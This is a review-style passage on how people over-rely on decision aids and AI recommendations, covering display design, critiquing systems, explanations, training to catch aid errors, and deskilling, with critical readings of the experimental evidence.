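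A companion report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) draws on both groups and concludes that an early suggestion can influence how people assess the situation as well as how they compare solutions. Its 30 pilots are the ones already described, so only the dispatchers add new evidence.

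Layton and colleagues propose that the planner show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot choose. Pilots would then have to look at the map to decide, which might help them notice how close one route runs to a storm. The researchers did not test this, and they warn that people may fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one. Both routes would also come from a planner that treats forecasts as certain. In Virk and Liu's survey on AI sales analyses, showing alternatives beside each step had mixed effects.

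### Forming a view first

If an early suggestion influences how people see the problem, a later one should influence them less. In a thesis on AI decision support, Zelun Tony Zhang concludes that recommendations can be useful but should come towards the end of the decision process. A pilot who writes down "west" before the planner proposes "east" will notice the disagreement and can investigate it, but might never have settled on west if the proposal had come first.

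A *cognitive forcing function* is a design feature that makes people think before they see or accept an answer, such as requiring them to record their own answer first. Making people ask for the suggestion also adds a step, but they can take it without forming an opinion first. In Case 3, the pilots who could request a route with a few clicks explored fewer directions than either of the other groups.

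People who record an answer may still abandon it. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, with advice from an AI. The researchers altered some of the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time, and compared people's initial answers with their final ones. On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so they would have done better without the AI.

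These figures could arise even if people found wrong advice no more convincing than right advice. Suppose they were right about 62% of the cars on their own, and that the AI's errors were unrelated to theirs. The AI would then contradict about 3.7 of each person's right answers and 2.3 of the wrong ones. Anyone who switched to the AI's answer in 27% of these disagreements, regardless of who was right, would make almost exactly the observed numbers of good and bad changes. People may have been unable to tell good advice from bad, since they received no feedback on their answers and rated the task as difficult.

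Everyone in this experiment started with their own answer, so it cannot show how many more people would have followed the AI if they had seen its answer first. Matschak and colleagues still recommend that people record an independent judgement before seeing the AI's explanation and be asked to justify any change they then make, but they did not test either measure.

A first answer is probably more useful if the reviewer also notes the facts behind it. If a baker writes "140 loaves, because of the festival" and the software recommends 100, she can check whether the software's inputs include the festival. If she has written only "140", she can only choose between the two numbers or average them.

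This order takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole task before she gets any help. She may also cling to a poor first answer, as the physicians who gained so little from GPT-4 may have done. In a case like the second storm, an unaided pilot may work on a southern route that the planner could have ruled out in a second. One compromise is to record the goal, the important facts and a rough preference, and then let the aid search for detailed solutions.

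### Commands and descriptions

A *command display* shows people what action to take, while a *status display* shows them the situation and lets them choose the action. Sarter and Schroeder, in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, compared the two with 27 pilots, who each flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither.

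Accurate information from either a status or a command display helped pilots deal with the ice. Pilots given inaccurate information performed worse than pilots without an aid, especially when they used command displays or met unfamiliar kinds of icing. Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume that the aid is perfectly reliable.

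Perfect reliability may be too strict a condition. Take some invented figures for how often people decide correctly:

| | Aid is right | Aid is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 95% | 40% |
| Description | 85% | 60% |

If the aid is right in a share q of cases, people given commands decide correctly in 40 + 55q per cent of cases, and people given descriptions in 60 + 25q per cent. Commands lead to more correct decisions once q is above two-thirds. At q = 0.95, descriptions are the better choice only if a mistake does more than 9.5 times as much harm when the aid is wrong as when it is right. That could well be true in aviation, where an aid may fail in the unfamiliar conditions that leave a pilot least room for error. It is less likely for an aid that sorts routine invoices.

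*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar contrast with 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought he might become violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as African-American or white, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

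Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to recommend calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Others received advice from an unbiased model or none. The advice was either a command ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag marking the call for risk of violence.

Without AI, participants treated the groups of men about equally. With biased commands, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion went unmentioned. The figures for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72. At odds 1.54 times as high, someone who called the police for 30% of white men would call them for about 40% of African-American men. With biased flags, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a detectable bias.

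The flags seem to have done less harm because people took less notice of them. The next table shows how many times higher the odds of calling the police were when the AI's advice pointed that way:

| | Command, unbiased model | Command, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

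Neither model's flags had a detectable effect on non-experts, who therefore avoided the biased model's bad advice but gained little from the unbiased model's good advice. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags and disregarded the biased model's. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians disregarded the biased model because it flagged more calls, and they may have thought it unreasonable to call the police that often.

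The comparison is limited because the two versions differed in how much advice people received as well as in its wording. When the model favoured medical help, the command version recommended it, while the flag version showed nothing. The advantage of flags is also less certain than the summary of the results implies. Judging from the reported intervals, flags clearly reduced bias against Muslim men compared with commands, but chance could explain the difference for African-American men among both clinicians and non-experts.

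A description leaves the choice of action open, but it can still slant the decision because its designer chose which aspect of the situation to describe. The phrase "risk of violence" draws attention to violence, just as the risk scores in Green and Chen's experiment made people give more weight to risk.

### Criticising the person's plan

A *critiquing system* waits for the person to propose an answer and then comments on it. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995), in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, tested one on medical technologists identifying antibodies in four cases. Those who used it made significantly fewer misdiagnoses than those who worked without an aid (p < 0.000005). This comparison shows that the critic was better than no aid, but not that a critic is better than a system that recommends an answer.

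Software that comments only after a person has defined the problem and chosen a goal should have some advantages. The frame is at least the person's own. The software can also give useful criticism without having enough information to solve the whole problem. In the second storm, software with only wind data could have warned pilots that their southern route faced headwinds.

In the third storm, a critic that treated forecasts as certain would not have flagged the eastern route. The pilot who had drawn that route himself might have taken the lack of comment as approval. Prescription alerts carry the same risk, since they also respond to a person's plan. The students in Lyell's study prescribed unsafe medicines more often when the software failed to flag them than when they had no alerts. A critic could reduce the risk by listing what it did and didn't check ("wind, fuel and forecast storms;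 not forecast errors"), though none of these experiments tested such a list.

A critic that objects too readily creates the opposite problem, because people learn to dismiss its comments as operators dismiss nuisance alarms. Critics also comment late, when the person has done most of the work and may be reluctant to start again.

### Why reasons often fail to help

Adam and colleagues cite earlier research in which making a model more explainable did not solve the problem of people following its mistakes, and sometimes made the mistakes harder to detect. Yet giving reasons ought to help people decide when to follow an aid. For example, a doctor who sees that a risk score depends heavily on a mistyped blood pressure can reject the score.

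An explanation covers only what the aid did with its inputs. In the case of the hospital score that predicted cost, software could truthfully explain a low score by listing a patient's small bills and rare admissions from the previous year. The doctor would still not learn about last week's diagnosis, and unless she was told that the score predicted cost, she could easily read the explanation as an account of the patient's health. Explanations are therefore better suited to exposing wrong answers than missing inputs or a badly chosen goal.

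Many explanations are also approximations. In the car experiment, about half of the participants saw a chart of how much each feature of the car had raised or lowered the AI's answer. Software had estimated these amounts by changing the features and recording how the answer changed. Matschak and colleagues note that such estimates may give an incomplete or even misleading picture of how a complex model works.

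They also argue that reasons have two opposing effects. Seeing the AI as more transparent was directly associated with fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one (−0.255 on a standardised scale). But participants who saw it as more transparent also thought it more competent and held it more responsible for the result, and these attitudes were associated with more of these switches (+0.211 and +0.217). The three effects add up to +0.173, so on balance these participants made more switches from right to wrong.

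This is weaker evidence against explanations than it appears, because the figures describe how transparent the AI seemed to people, and the charts raised that impression only modestly. Participants who saw the charts made slightly more bad changes, but chance could explain the difference (a correlation of 0.105 among 200 people). Participants also answered the questions about trust and responsibility after the task, so someone who had often followed the AI might have rated it as competent to justify having done so. The experiment does give a reason to doubt that explanations helped, since they did not clearly increase good changes either.

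Experts may find a system's reasons unhelpful because those reasons don't address what the experts find difficult. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) notes that clinicians often complain that systems highlight cases they already know about and offer little on the complex ones, where they want help. The researchers observed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians to think aloud about treating patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each physician worked on four cases, three of them with different AI displays.

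The displays contained eight kinds of information. Some described the case, for example by listing how a patient differed from the 100 most similar patients in the records. Others gave a risk score, showed what doctors had done for similar patients, or recommended a treatment. Physicians used different kinds of information for different purposes, such as resolving contradictions, considering alternatives or settling on a plan. They valued information that added to what they knew and suited the decision they were making at that moment.

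Sivaraman and colleagues recommend focusing on decisions where practice varies and clinicians have discretion. Their method is suited to studying how doctors use information in their thinking, but it cannot establish which display leads to better treatment. Only five or six physicians decided each case with each display, and sepsis cases like these often have no agreed right answer.

Some of the displays could also mislead as the asthma rule did. They let a physician select a treatment and see the risk of death among similar patients who had received it. If doctors had given a drug mainly to the sickest patients, the displayed risk could be high even if the drug saved lives.

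### Showing only selected facts

An aid can also pick out a few facts about a case and leave the conclusion to the reader. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, analyse mathematically which facts it should show. The reader can verify each fact, and she can combine it with her private information more easily than she could a finished recommendation. But she also has to interpret the aid's choice of facts.

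Write X for all the facts about a case, I for the set that the software shows, X_I for the values of those facts, and σ for the rule that chooses the set. Guo and Spiess compare two kinds of reader. A *sophisticated* reader takes the rule into account and believes

P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I).

A *naive* reader treats the selection as if it carried no information and believes

P(X | X_I).

Suppose a patient has two blood tests, A and B, each abnormal in 20% of patients independently of the other. The software can show only one result. It shows an abnormal one if there is one, and otherwise shows A. If it shows "A: normal", a sophisticated doctor concludes that B is normal too, because the software would otherwise have shown B. A naive doctor still thinks there is a 20% chance that B is abnormal, an error called selection neglect.

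Guo and Spiess show that designing for a sophisticated reader can work badly, because the rule for selecting what to show can act as a code. In an extreme case, software could show a patient's height to mean "admit" and shoe size to mean "send home". A sophisticated reader who knew the code would need nothing else, while a naive one would learn only the patient's height or shoe size. The best rule for sophisticated readers can also be impractical to compute, because the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

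Designing for naive readers is easier. When facts are independent, these readers assume that any fact they can't see is about average, so software should show them the unusual ones. Guo and Spiess simulated this with data on about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St Paul area. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the simulated reader's loss, a measure of error, by more than half compared with showing the same facts for every home.

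Showing more facts does not always help. Suppose a flat is unusually large, which adds $100,000 to its price, but stands beside a motorway, which takes $100,000 off, leaving the price average. A naive buyer who sees only one of these facts would misjudge the price by $100,000, while one who sees neither would estimate it correctly. In the simulation, showing ten selected facts led to better results than showing all 43 facts other than price.

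That last result partly reflects a generous assumption. The software had access to all 44 characteristics in the model, including the price, so it could choose facts that pointed towards the actual price. An aid in use would have only its own prediction to go on. If that prediction were wrong, the aid might hide the facts that would have revealed the error. The buyer might also know that the motorway is about to close, in which case she needs to be shown that it is there.

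The simulation involved no human readers, and the main model assumes that the software's designer and the reader want the same thing. A designer with a different aim could mislead people with only true facts. Telling readers why each fact appears may not be enough, since many of Enke's participants neglected the hidden numbers even though they knew the rule. A display could also remind readers to think about what it leaves out, as Enke did with his participants, and offer a button that opens the full record.

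### Matching the form to the likely fault

These forms can be combined. A pilot could give a planning aid a goal and a rough direction, see the best route on each side of the storm, and then get feedback on the one he chooses. Which combination is sensible depends on how reliable the aid is, how much the person knows that the aid does not, and how much time there is to check the recommendation.

| Choice | Benefit | Cost |
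|---|---|---|
| Recommendation first | Saves time and finds efficient options that people miss | People may treat it as the default and hold alternatives to a higher standard |
| Own view first | Makes disagreement with the aid visible | Takes longer; people may still give way to bad advice, or cling to a poor first answer |
| Several answers | Gives people something to compare | All may share one fault, and people may look no further |
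| Command | People follow it more, which helps when it is right | Does more harm when it is wrong |
| Description | Leaves the action to the person and does less harm when wrong | People may disregard sound information |
| Critique of the person's plan | The person sets the goal and defines the problem | People may take silence as approval |
| Reasons | Can expose a misread or misused input | Can raise trust without helping people spot errors, and leave out what the aid lacked |
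| Selected facts | Quick to read and possible to verify | People may assume that everything unseen is ordinary |

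## Training people to check

An organisation that buys its software usually can't change how the software presents advice, but it can train the people who use it. Researchers have warned people that an aid makes mistakes, shown them some of those mistakes during practice, held them accountable for their decisions, and taught them about common errors of judgement. Several of these methods reduced errors, mostly in tests taken within hours of the training. But the training nearly always dealt with wrong answers or missed alarms, so there is little direct evidence that it can teach people to notice a slanted frame or a missing input.

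### Skill or distrust

A course can make people catch more faults by making them more suspicious. Suppose that before a course, a reviewer overrides 40% of faulty recommendations and 10% of sound ones, and that after it she overrides 60% of faulty ones. If the course only lowered her threshold for overriding, the signal detection model predicts that she will also override about 22% of sound recommendations. If she still overrides only 10% of them, she has become better at distinguishing faulty recommendations from sound ones.

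Scoring each kind of fault separately also helps. A reviewer who distrusts the aid in general should check everything it does more closely, but one who has only learned to spot one kind of fault may miss the others as often as before.

### Being told about the risk

Training can be as short as a one-sentence warning. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested several such warnings in three experiments. Participants imagined that they were clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture mixed dark and light cells, and the majority colour determined the diagnosis. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 samples. It was wrong about all ten samples with one mixture (40% dark cells in Experiment 1, 60% in the others) and right about the rest. Participants were then told that the AI was off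 and classified 25 more samples alone.

The table shows how often people misdiagnosed the mixture that the AI got wrong. The figures for Experiment 2 are averages of two subgroups.

| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
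| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise an AI's errors than its accuracy, but Experiment 1, with 175 students, doesn't establish this, because the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups never differed significantly. The "20% wrong" group did make significantly fewer errors than the group told nothing, though only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Kim and Song, whom Vicente and Matute cite, had earlier found that people were less likely to accept an AI's recommendations when given either figure than when given none, and that the wording made no difference.

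In the other two experiments, some participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. In Experiment 2, with 198 people recruited online, those who read the warning made fewer errors both with the AI and afterwards. In Experiment 3, with 243 people, the same warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. Nothing in the two designs obviously explains why the results differed.

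People kept the AI's bias after they stopped using it. In Experiment 3, people who had used the AI without a warning misdiagnosed 24% of the critical samples on their own, compared with 6% among people who had never used it. The warned group, at 15%, did not differ significantly from either. Judging from the reported averages, the warning could have reduced these later errors by anywhere from 0 to about 18 percentage points. People who had used the AI also tended to give the diagnosis it favored on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, and the warnings did not detectably reduce this in the first two experiments. The online experiments took about 14 minutes in all, so they show only that the bias lasted for minutes.

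On the samples that the AI got right, participants who read a warning made no more errors than those who didn't. They may have judged the AI's answers well, but they could also have done very well by distrusting the AI and ignoring it, because the task was so easy that people without an AI got nearly every sample right. On a harder task, the warning might have led to more errors on these samples. Vicente and Matute mention another study in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

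People can also know roughly how often an aid fails without recognizing when it has failed. In Experiment 1, people who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy later estimated that it was wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and both informed groups overestimated it by more. Yet the uninformed group had followed the AI's mistakes most often.

A slightly longer lesson explains how people go wrong. Skitka reports a second experiment in the flight simulator, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. The aid gave six wrong prompts. Students who were told they could verify prompts against the gauges and map followed an average of 3.8 of them, and those who were told they must verify followed 3.3. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them, and were also told to verify every prompt. They followed 2.6. Only the lesson on the two errors made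 a significant difference. Adding the word "Verify" to every prompt did not help, and neither did a second crew member.

None of these measures reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.9 out of six. A likely reason is that a wrong prompt can remind people of the lesson, but they get no reminder when the aid gives no prompt. They also get no reminder when an input is missing.

The abstract of the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's result is compatible with that if "prevented" means eliminated, since students who had the lesson still followed 43% of the wrong prompts.

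### Meeting the aid's errors in practice

People seem to learn more from a failure than from a warning that failures are possible. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an aid was supposed to sound an alarm, name the fault and propose a repair. The students could open gauges and graphs to check the aid. They had already spent four hours learning to find faults by hand, and the researchers had warned all of them that the aid might fail.

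During training, half of the students also worked with an aid that missed two faults out of ten, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how many faults they had detected. The other half trained with an aid that caught every fault. All the students then ran the system for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred.

When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of the students who had only received the warning missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had practised with such failures. At the aid's next miss, three faults later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned students had apparently learned about as much from one real failure as the others had from training, but practice lets people make their first mistake where it does no harm.

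However, practice with one kind of failure did not clearly help students catch another. For the last fault, the aid sounded the alarm but named the wrong cause. About 74% of the students accepted its diagnosis, and practice with missed alarms made no difference. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead. Those students later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the gauges more often while the aid was silent. Only 23 students completed the 2008 experiment, too few to rule out some carry-over from one kind of failure to the other.

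A larger experiment with the same kind of simulation confirms that seeing the aid fail once can help. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 engineering students, half of whom received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. At the end, the aid gave all the students a wrong diagnosis. Of the 44 who had seen it fail before, 2 followed the diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 who had not (20.4%).

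It is less clear how long this protection lasts. Among students who received only five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, none of the 22 who had seen an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 of the 22 who had not. In a longer version with 20 correct diagnoses, 2 students who had seen a failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 3 who had not. Those who had seen a failure still checked more of the relevant readings throughout the two hours (97% against 92%), so they had not simply forgotten it. With so few errors in either group, chance could account for much of the change.

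Five of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four seem not to have taken in what they saw, and one could report the contradiction but followed the aid anyway. A trainer who records only whether people open the right screen would count all five as careful. Asking people to state what the readings show would help identify those who opened them without taking them in.

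The students seem to have learned something closer to a skill than to general distrust of the aid, though the skill was very limited in scope. General distrust would probably have made them more careful about both alarms and diagnoses, but in Bahner's experiments they became more careful only about the function that had failed. They also checked the aid more, which does not necessarily mean they rejected more of its diagnoses. Distrust may still have played a part, because trust fell sharply after a failure in Reichenbach's experiment, and neither team measured how often students rejected correct diagnoses.

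For the same reason, practice with wrong answers is unlikely to teach people to notice other kinds of fault. The students had all the information they needed on their screens, and the goal of keeping the crew's air breathable was clear. If practice with missed alarms does not help people catch even wrong diagnoses from the same aid, it is unlikely to help a doctor notice that a correct risk score measures cost.

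### Having to answer for the decision

Holding people accountable makes them expect questions about their work but doesn't teach them anything new. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they had to account for either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

The results for professionals are weaker. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made airline pilots accountable in simulated flights, the pilots' performance did not change significantly. Pilots who already *felt* accountable did better, however. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that, among students and pilots combined, those who felt more accountable also checked the aid more and made fewer errors. This is only a correlation, since conscientious people may be more likely both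 to feel accountable and to check their instruments. Perhaps the experiment had little effect because pilots, unlike students in a laboratory, are used to answering for their performance.

Accountability may also backfire if people have to explain only some of their decisions. If a hospital asks doctors to justify every override but never an acceptance, accepting becomes the easier and safer choice. In Beck's experiment, workers who had to type in a correction whenever they rejected a suggestion let more errors through. It would be fairer to ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, including accepted ones. None of these experiments compared the two rules, so this is an inference.

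Even well-designed accountability only gives people a reason to look, without telling them what to look for. Someone who has never thought to ask what a score measures won't necessarily think of it just because a supervisor might call. In Virk and Liu's survey, the chance of a bonus did not lead anyone to notice the AI's restriction on advertising spending.

### General training in judgement

Teaching people about bias in general might work better than training them with one aid, which may be too narrow. In 2015, Morewedge and colleagues tested general training in two experiments, each covering three biases. Some participants watched a video that explained the biases, and others played a computer game that also gave them practice and personal feedback. The games helped more than the videos, reducing biased answers by at least 30% immediately and by at least 20% two months or more later.

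The improvement lasted much longer than the effects of any training with decision aids have been shown to last. It also extended to types of problem that the training had not covered, but the test problems did not include a machine's recommendation. The training addressed six biases, including two that matter to a reviewer, *confirmation bias* (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and *anchoring* (staying too close to the first number one sees). It did not address framing effects or selection neglect.

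People might also do better on a bias test because they know it is one. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed this in a 2019 study of 290 graduate students who received training against confirmation bias. Some students trained before working on a business case in their ordinary courses and others trained afterwards, and nobody told them the case was related to the training. Those who had already trained were less likely to choose the worse option, which a one-sided reading of the evidence favoured. The timetable determined who trained before the case, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

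The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Before the real launch, engineers looked for a link between temperature and seal damage using only the flights with damage. Including the flights without damage, nearly all of them in warmer weather, would have made the danger of cold much clearer. People do better on this kind of decision if they ask what data are missing, so this study comes closest of all these to testing whether people notice missing inputs. However, the students had no decision aid, and they judged evidence about a single decision rather than reviewing a series of recommendations.

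Some narrower measures have helped people notice omissions. Enke's reminder to consider the hidden numbers reduced selection neglect, and people listed more goals when Bond and his colleagues warned them that they had forgotten some. Both prompts came during the task, so these results do not show that someone would remember to check for omissions unprompted a month later.

### Courses in using AI

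Organisations that want employees to check AI output often send them on a course. Sánchez reviews a trial of corrupted diagnostic advice. The physicians in the trial had all completed such a course, but the bad advice still made their reasoning less accurate.

The trial does not show whether the AI course worked, because the researchers randomised the advice and not the course. It shows only that bad advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. Physicians without the course might have done even worse. To measure the course's effect, researchers would have to give it to a random half of the physicians, then give both halves the same mixture of sound and faulty advice. Including sound advice would let them check whether the trained physicians had merely become more sceptical of all advice.

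Many professionals have had no such course. Van Zyl (2026) writes in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* that psychologists know AI tools mainly from the media and advertising, and most have a limited understanding of how the tools work. A general course would fill part of that gap, but it probably wouldn't cover the specific tool a professional uses. For example, a doctor can learn how language models produce text and still not know that her hospital's risk score predicts cost.

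A short briefing on what a specific aid predicts, what it uses and what it leaves out might help people notice frames and missing inputs more than a longer course on AI in general, though no experiment has compared them. Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced forecasters' errors by giving them a list of the algorithm's inputs, without explaining how it worked.

The kinds of training differ in how much work they require, how long their effects have been shown to last and which faults they cover:

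| Training | What the trainee does | What changed | Latest test | Faults covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning (Vicente and Matute) | Reads a sentence or two | Fewer errors with the AI on in two of three experiments | Minutes later | One repeated wrong answer |
| Lesson on the two errors (Skitka) | Learns how people misuse aids | Fewer commission errors, no fewer omission errors | Same session | Wrong and missing prompts |
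| Practice with failures (Bahner and colleagues, Reichenbach and colleagues) | Works with an aid that sometimes fails | Fewer errors of the kind practised | About two hours later | Missed alarms or wrong diagnoses |
| Accountability | Expects to explain the decision | Fewer errors among students, no clear change among pilots | Same session | Wrong and missing prompts |
| Game about biases | Practises on problems and gets personal feedback | Fewer biased answers | Two months or more later | Six biases, without an aid |
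| Course in AI | Completes 20 hours of training | Unknown, because everyone took it | Not applicable | Corrupted diagnostic advice |

### A sample session

Trainers can combine the better-supported elements into a session of about two hours. Suppose a hospital wants to train the doctors who use its risk score to choose patients for a care programme.

1. Each doctor reads six patient records without a score. She decides whom to enrol and writes down the facts behind each decision.
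2. She reviews 20 new patients with a recommendation from the aid. Twelve recommendations are sound and eight are faulty, two for each kind of fault. In two cases the record contradicts the score. In two, the score is accurate but ranks patients by cost when the programme is for the sickest. In two, a letter reports a diagnosis from last week that the aid did not use. In the last two, a notice wrongly claims that enrolment closes today.
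3. After each case, she states what the evidence shows and whether she accepts the recommendation. The trainer then tells her whether it was sound. If it was not, the trainer names the fault and the question that would have exposed it.
4. Eight weeks later, she reviews recommendations from a different aid, such as one that schedules follow-up appointments. Some contain new examples of the same four kinds of fault, and nobody reminds her of the training.

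Nobody has tested this whole session. Practice with an aid that fails has the best support, since it reduced errors in the spacecraft experiments. Those experiments tested only missed alarms and wrong diagnoses, so we can only infer that such practice would also help with frames, missing inputs and false deadlines. The session includes every kind of fault because what the students learned was narrow. If the hospital's software also raises alerts, the session should include patients for whom it failed to raise one.

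The value of the unaided attempt is also inferred. Everyone in the spacecraft experiments learned to find faults by hand before using the aid, so we cannot tell from the results what that practice contributed. An unaided attempt gives each doctor a list of the facts she considers important before the aid can influence it. It also lets the trainer see whether the doctor can do the task, because the aid can't be the reason she overlooks last week's diagnosis if she hasn't seen a score.

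Feedback has more support, though not in exactly this form. Bahner's students received it after each block of practice, and the games that worked better than videos included personal feedback. But the games also included practice, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the feedback contributed. The content of the feedback probably matters, because people in Enke's experiment who learned only the true average after each practice task kept neglecting the hidden numbers. The trainer therefore names the missing fact instead of just giving the right answer. Giving feedback after every case, rather than at the end of a block, is also an inference.

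Asking doctors to state the evidence is meant to prevent the mistake made by the students who opened every reading without taking it in, but no experiment has tested whether it does.

The session has eight faults in 20 cases, far more than doctors are likely to meet at work, and the trainer should tell them this. The delayed test should use a fault rate closer to that of everyday work.

Earlier research on biases tested people eight weeks after training, and Sellier's study tested them without announcing it. Neither involved reviewing an aid's recommendations. The hospital also needs a comparison group, since doctors may improve over eight weeks through ordinary experience. If it has 60 doctors, it could train a randomly chosen 30 in March, test all 60 in May and train the rest in June.

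If the trained doctors override more faulty recommendations in May than the untrained ones do, but no more of the sound ones, they have learned to tell the two apart. If they override more of both, the session may have taught little except suspicion, and the hospital should add sound cases before it trains the second group. If they improve only on scores that contradict the record, the hospital should rework the cases on cost and last week's diagnosis, because doctors are least likely to learn about those faults from the screen.

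## Keeping the skill while using the system every day

A doctor who learns to check a risk score may then use the score every working day for years. Daily use can leave her less able to work without it in three ways. She may lose an ability she once had, which is called *deskilling*. If she has had the score since the start of her career, she may never develop the ability, which *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls *never-skilling*. Or she may still have the ability but be out of the habit of using it.

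Each loss needs its own evidence and remedy. To show deskilling, researchers have to test people unaided before and after they use the aid, and compare them with similar people who never had it. To show never-skilling, they have to compare people who learned with the aid to people who learned without it. An unused ability should come back as soon as the person has a reason to try, so more training would be unnecessary.

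### Abilities that fade

The most direct medical evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Sánchez reviews a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland and counted only colonoscopies performed without AI. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures (226 of 795) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months afterwards.

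The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who went without AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the season or some other change at the clinics may have contributed to the fall. Three months is also too short to show whether the fall lasted. The figures also don't show whether doctors had lost an ability or just searched less carefully when the AI was off.

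A Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
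| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the second period, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. They suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, in which case the doctors still had the ability but weren't using it. But they also cite a three-year study by Okumura and others in which detection without AI held steady while AI was in use. That counts against their explanation, unless ordinary improvement over the three years hid a loss.

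The two results may not conflict. The experienced Norwegian doctors got no detectable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The Norwegian trial also ignored polyps under 5 mm, which are among those that AI helps doctors find. Its margin of error is wide, and the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a final rate anywhere from about 23% to 31%. The low end would be a fall nearly as large as the Polish one.

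Reviewers describe this evidence differently. Heudel, Crochet and Filori conclude that the few existing studies "consistently demonstrate" that AI can impair doctors' performance or reduce their chances to practise. Sánchez identifies only the Polish study as direct evidence of lost skill. The first conclusion is broader because it includes impaired performance, and a doctor who follows bad advice can perform worse without having lost any skill. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, reports that nearly 75% of clinicians in an industry survey worried about deskilling, but says there is little evidence so far that deskilling will be widespread.

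In a randomized aviation experiment, *Cognitive skill degradation*, Volz (2018) taught students to calculate headings, flight times and fuel with a hand-held manual device, then tested them five times over nine weeks. Of the 59 who started, 46 finished. One group always used the manual device, one alternated between it and a tablet, and one used the tablet for the three middle sessions.

| Group | First session, by hand | Last session, by hand |
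|---|---|---|
| Always manual | 73% correct | 50% correct |
| Alternating | 75% | 47% |
| Tablet in between | 78% | 37% |

Accuracy fell significantly more in the tablet group than in the manual group (p = 0.045), although the final scores did not differ significantly. The manual group's accuracy also fell, nearly all of it between the first and second sessions, and continued practice did not reverse the decline. Volz gave the students no feedback after the sessions, so they may have been practising their mistakes.

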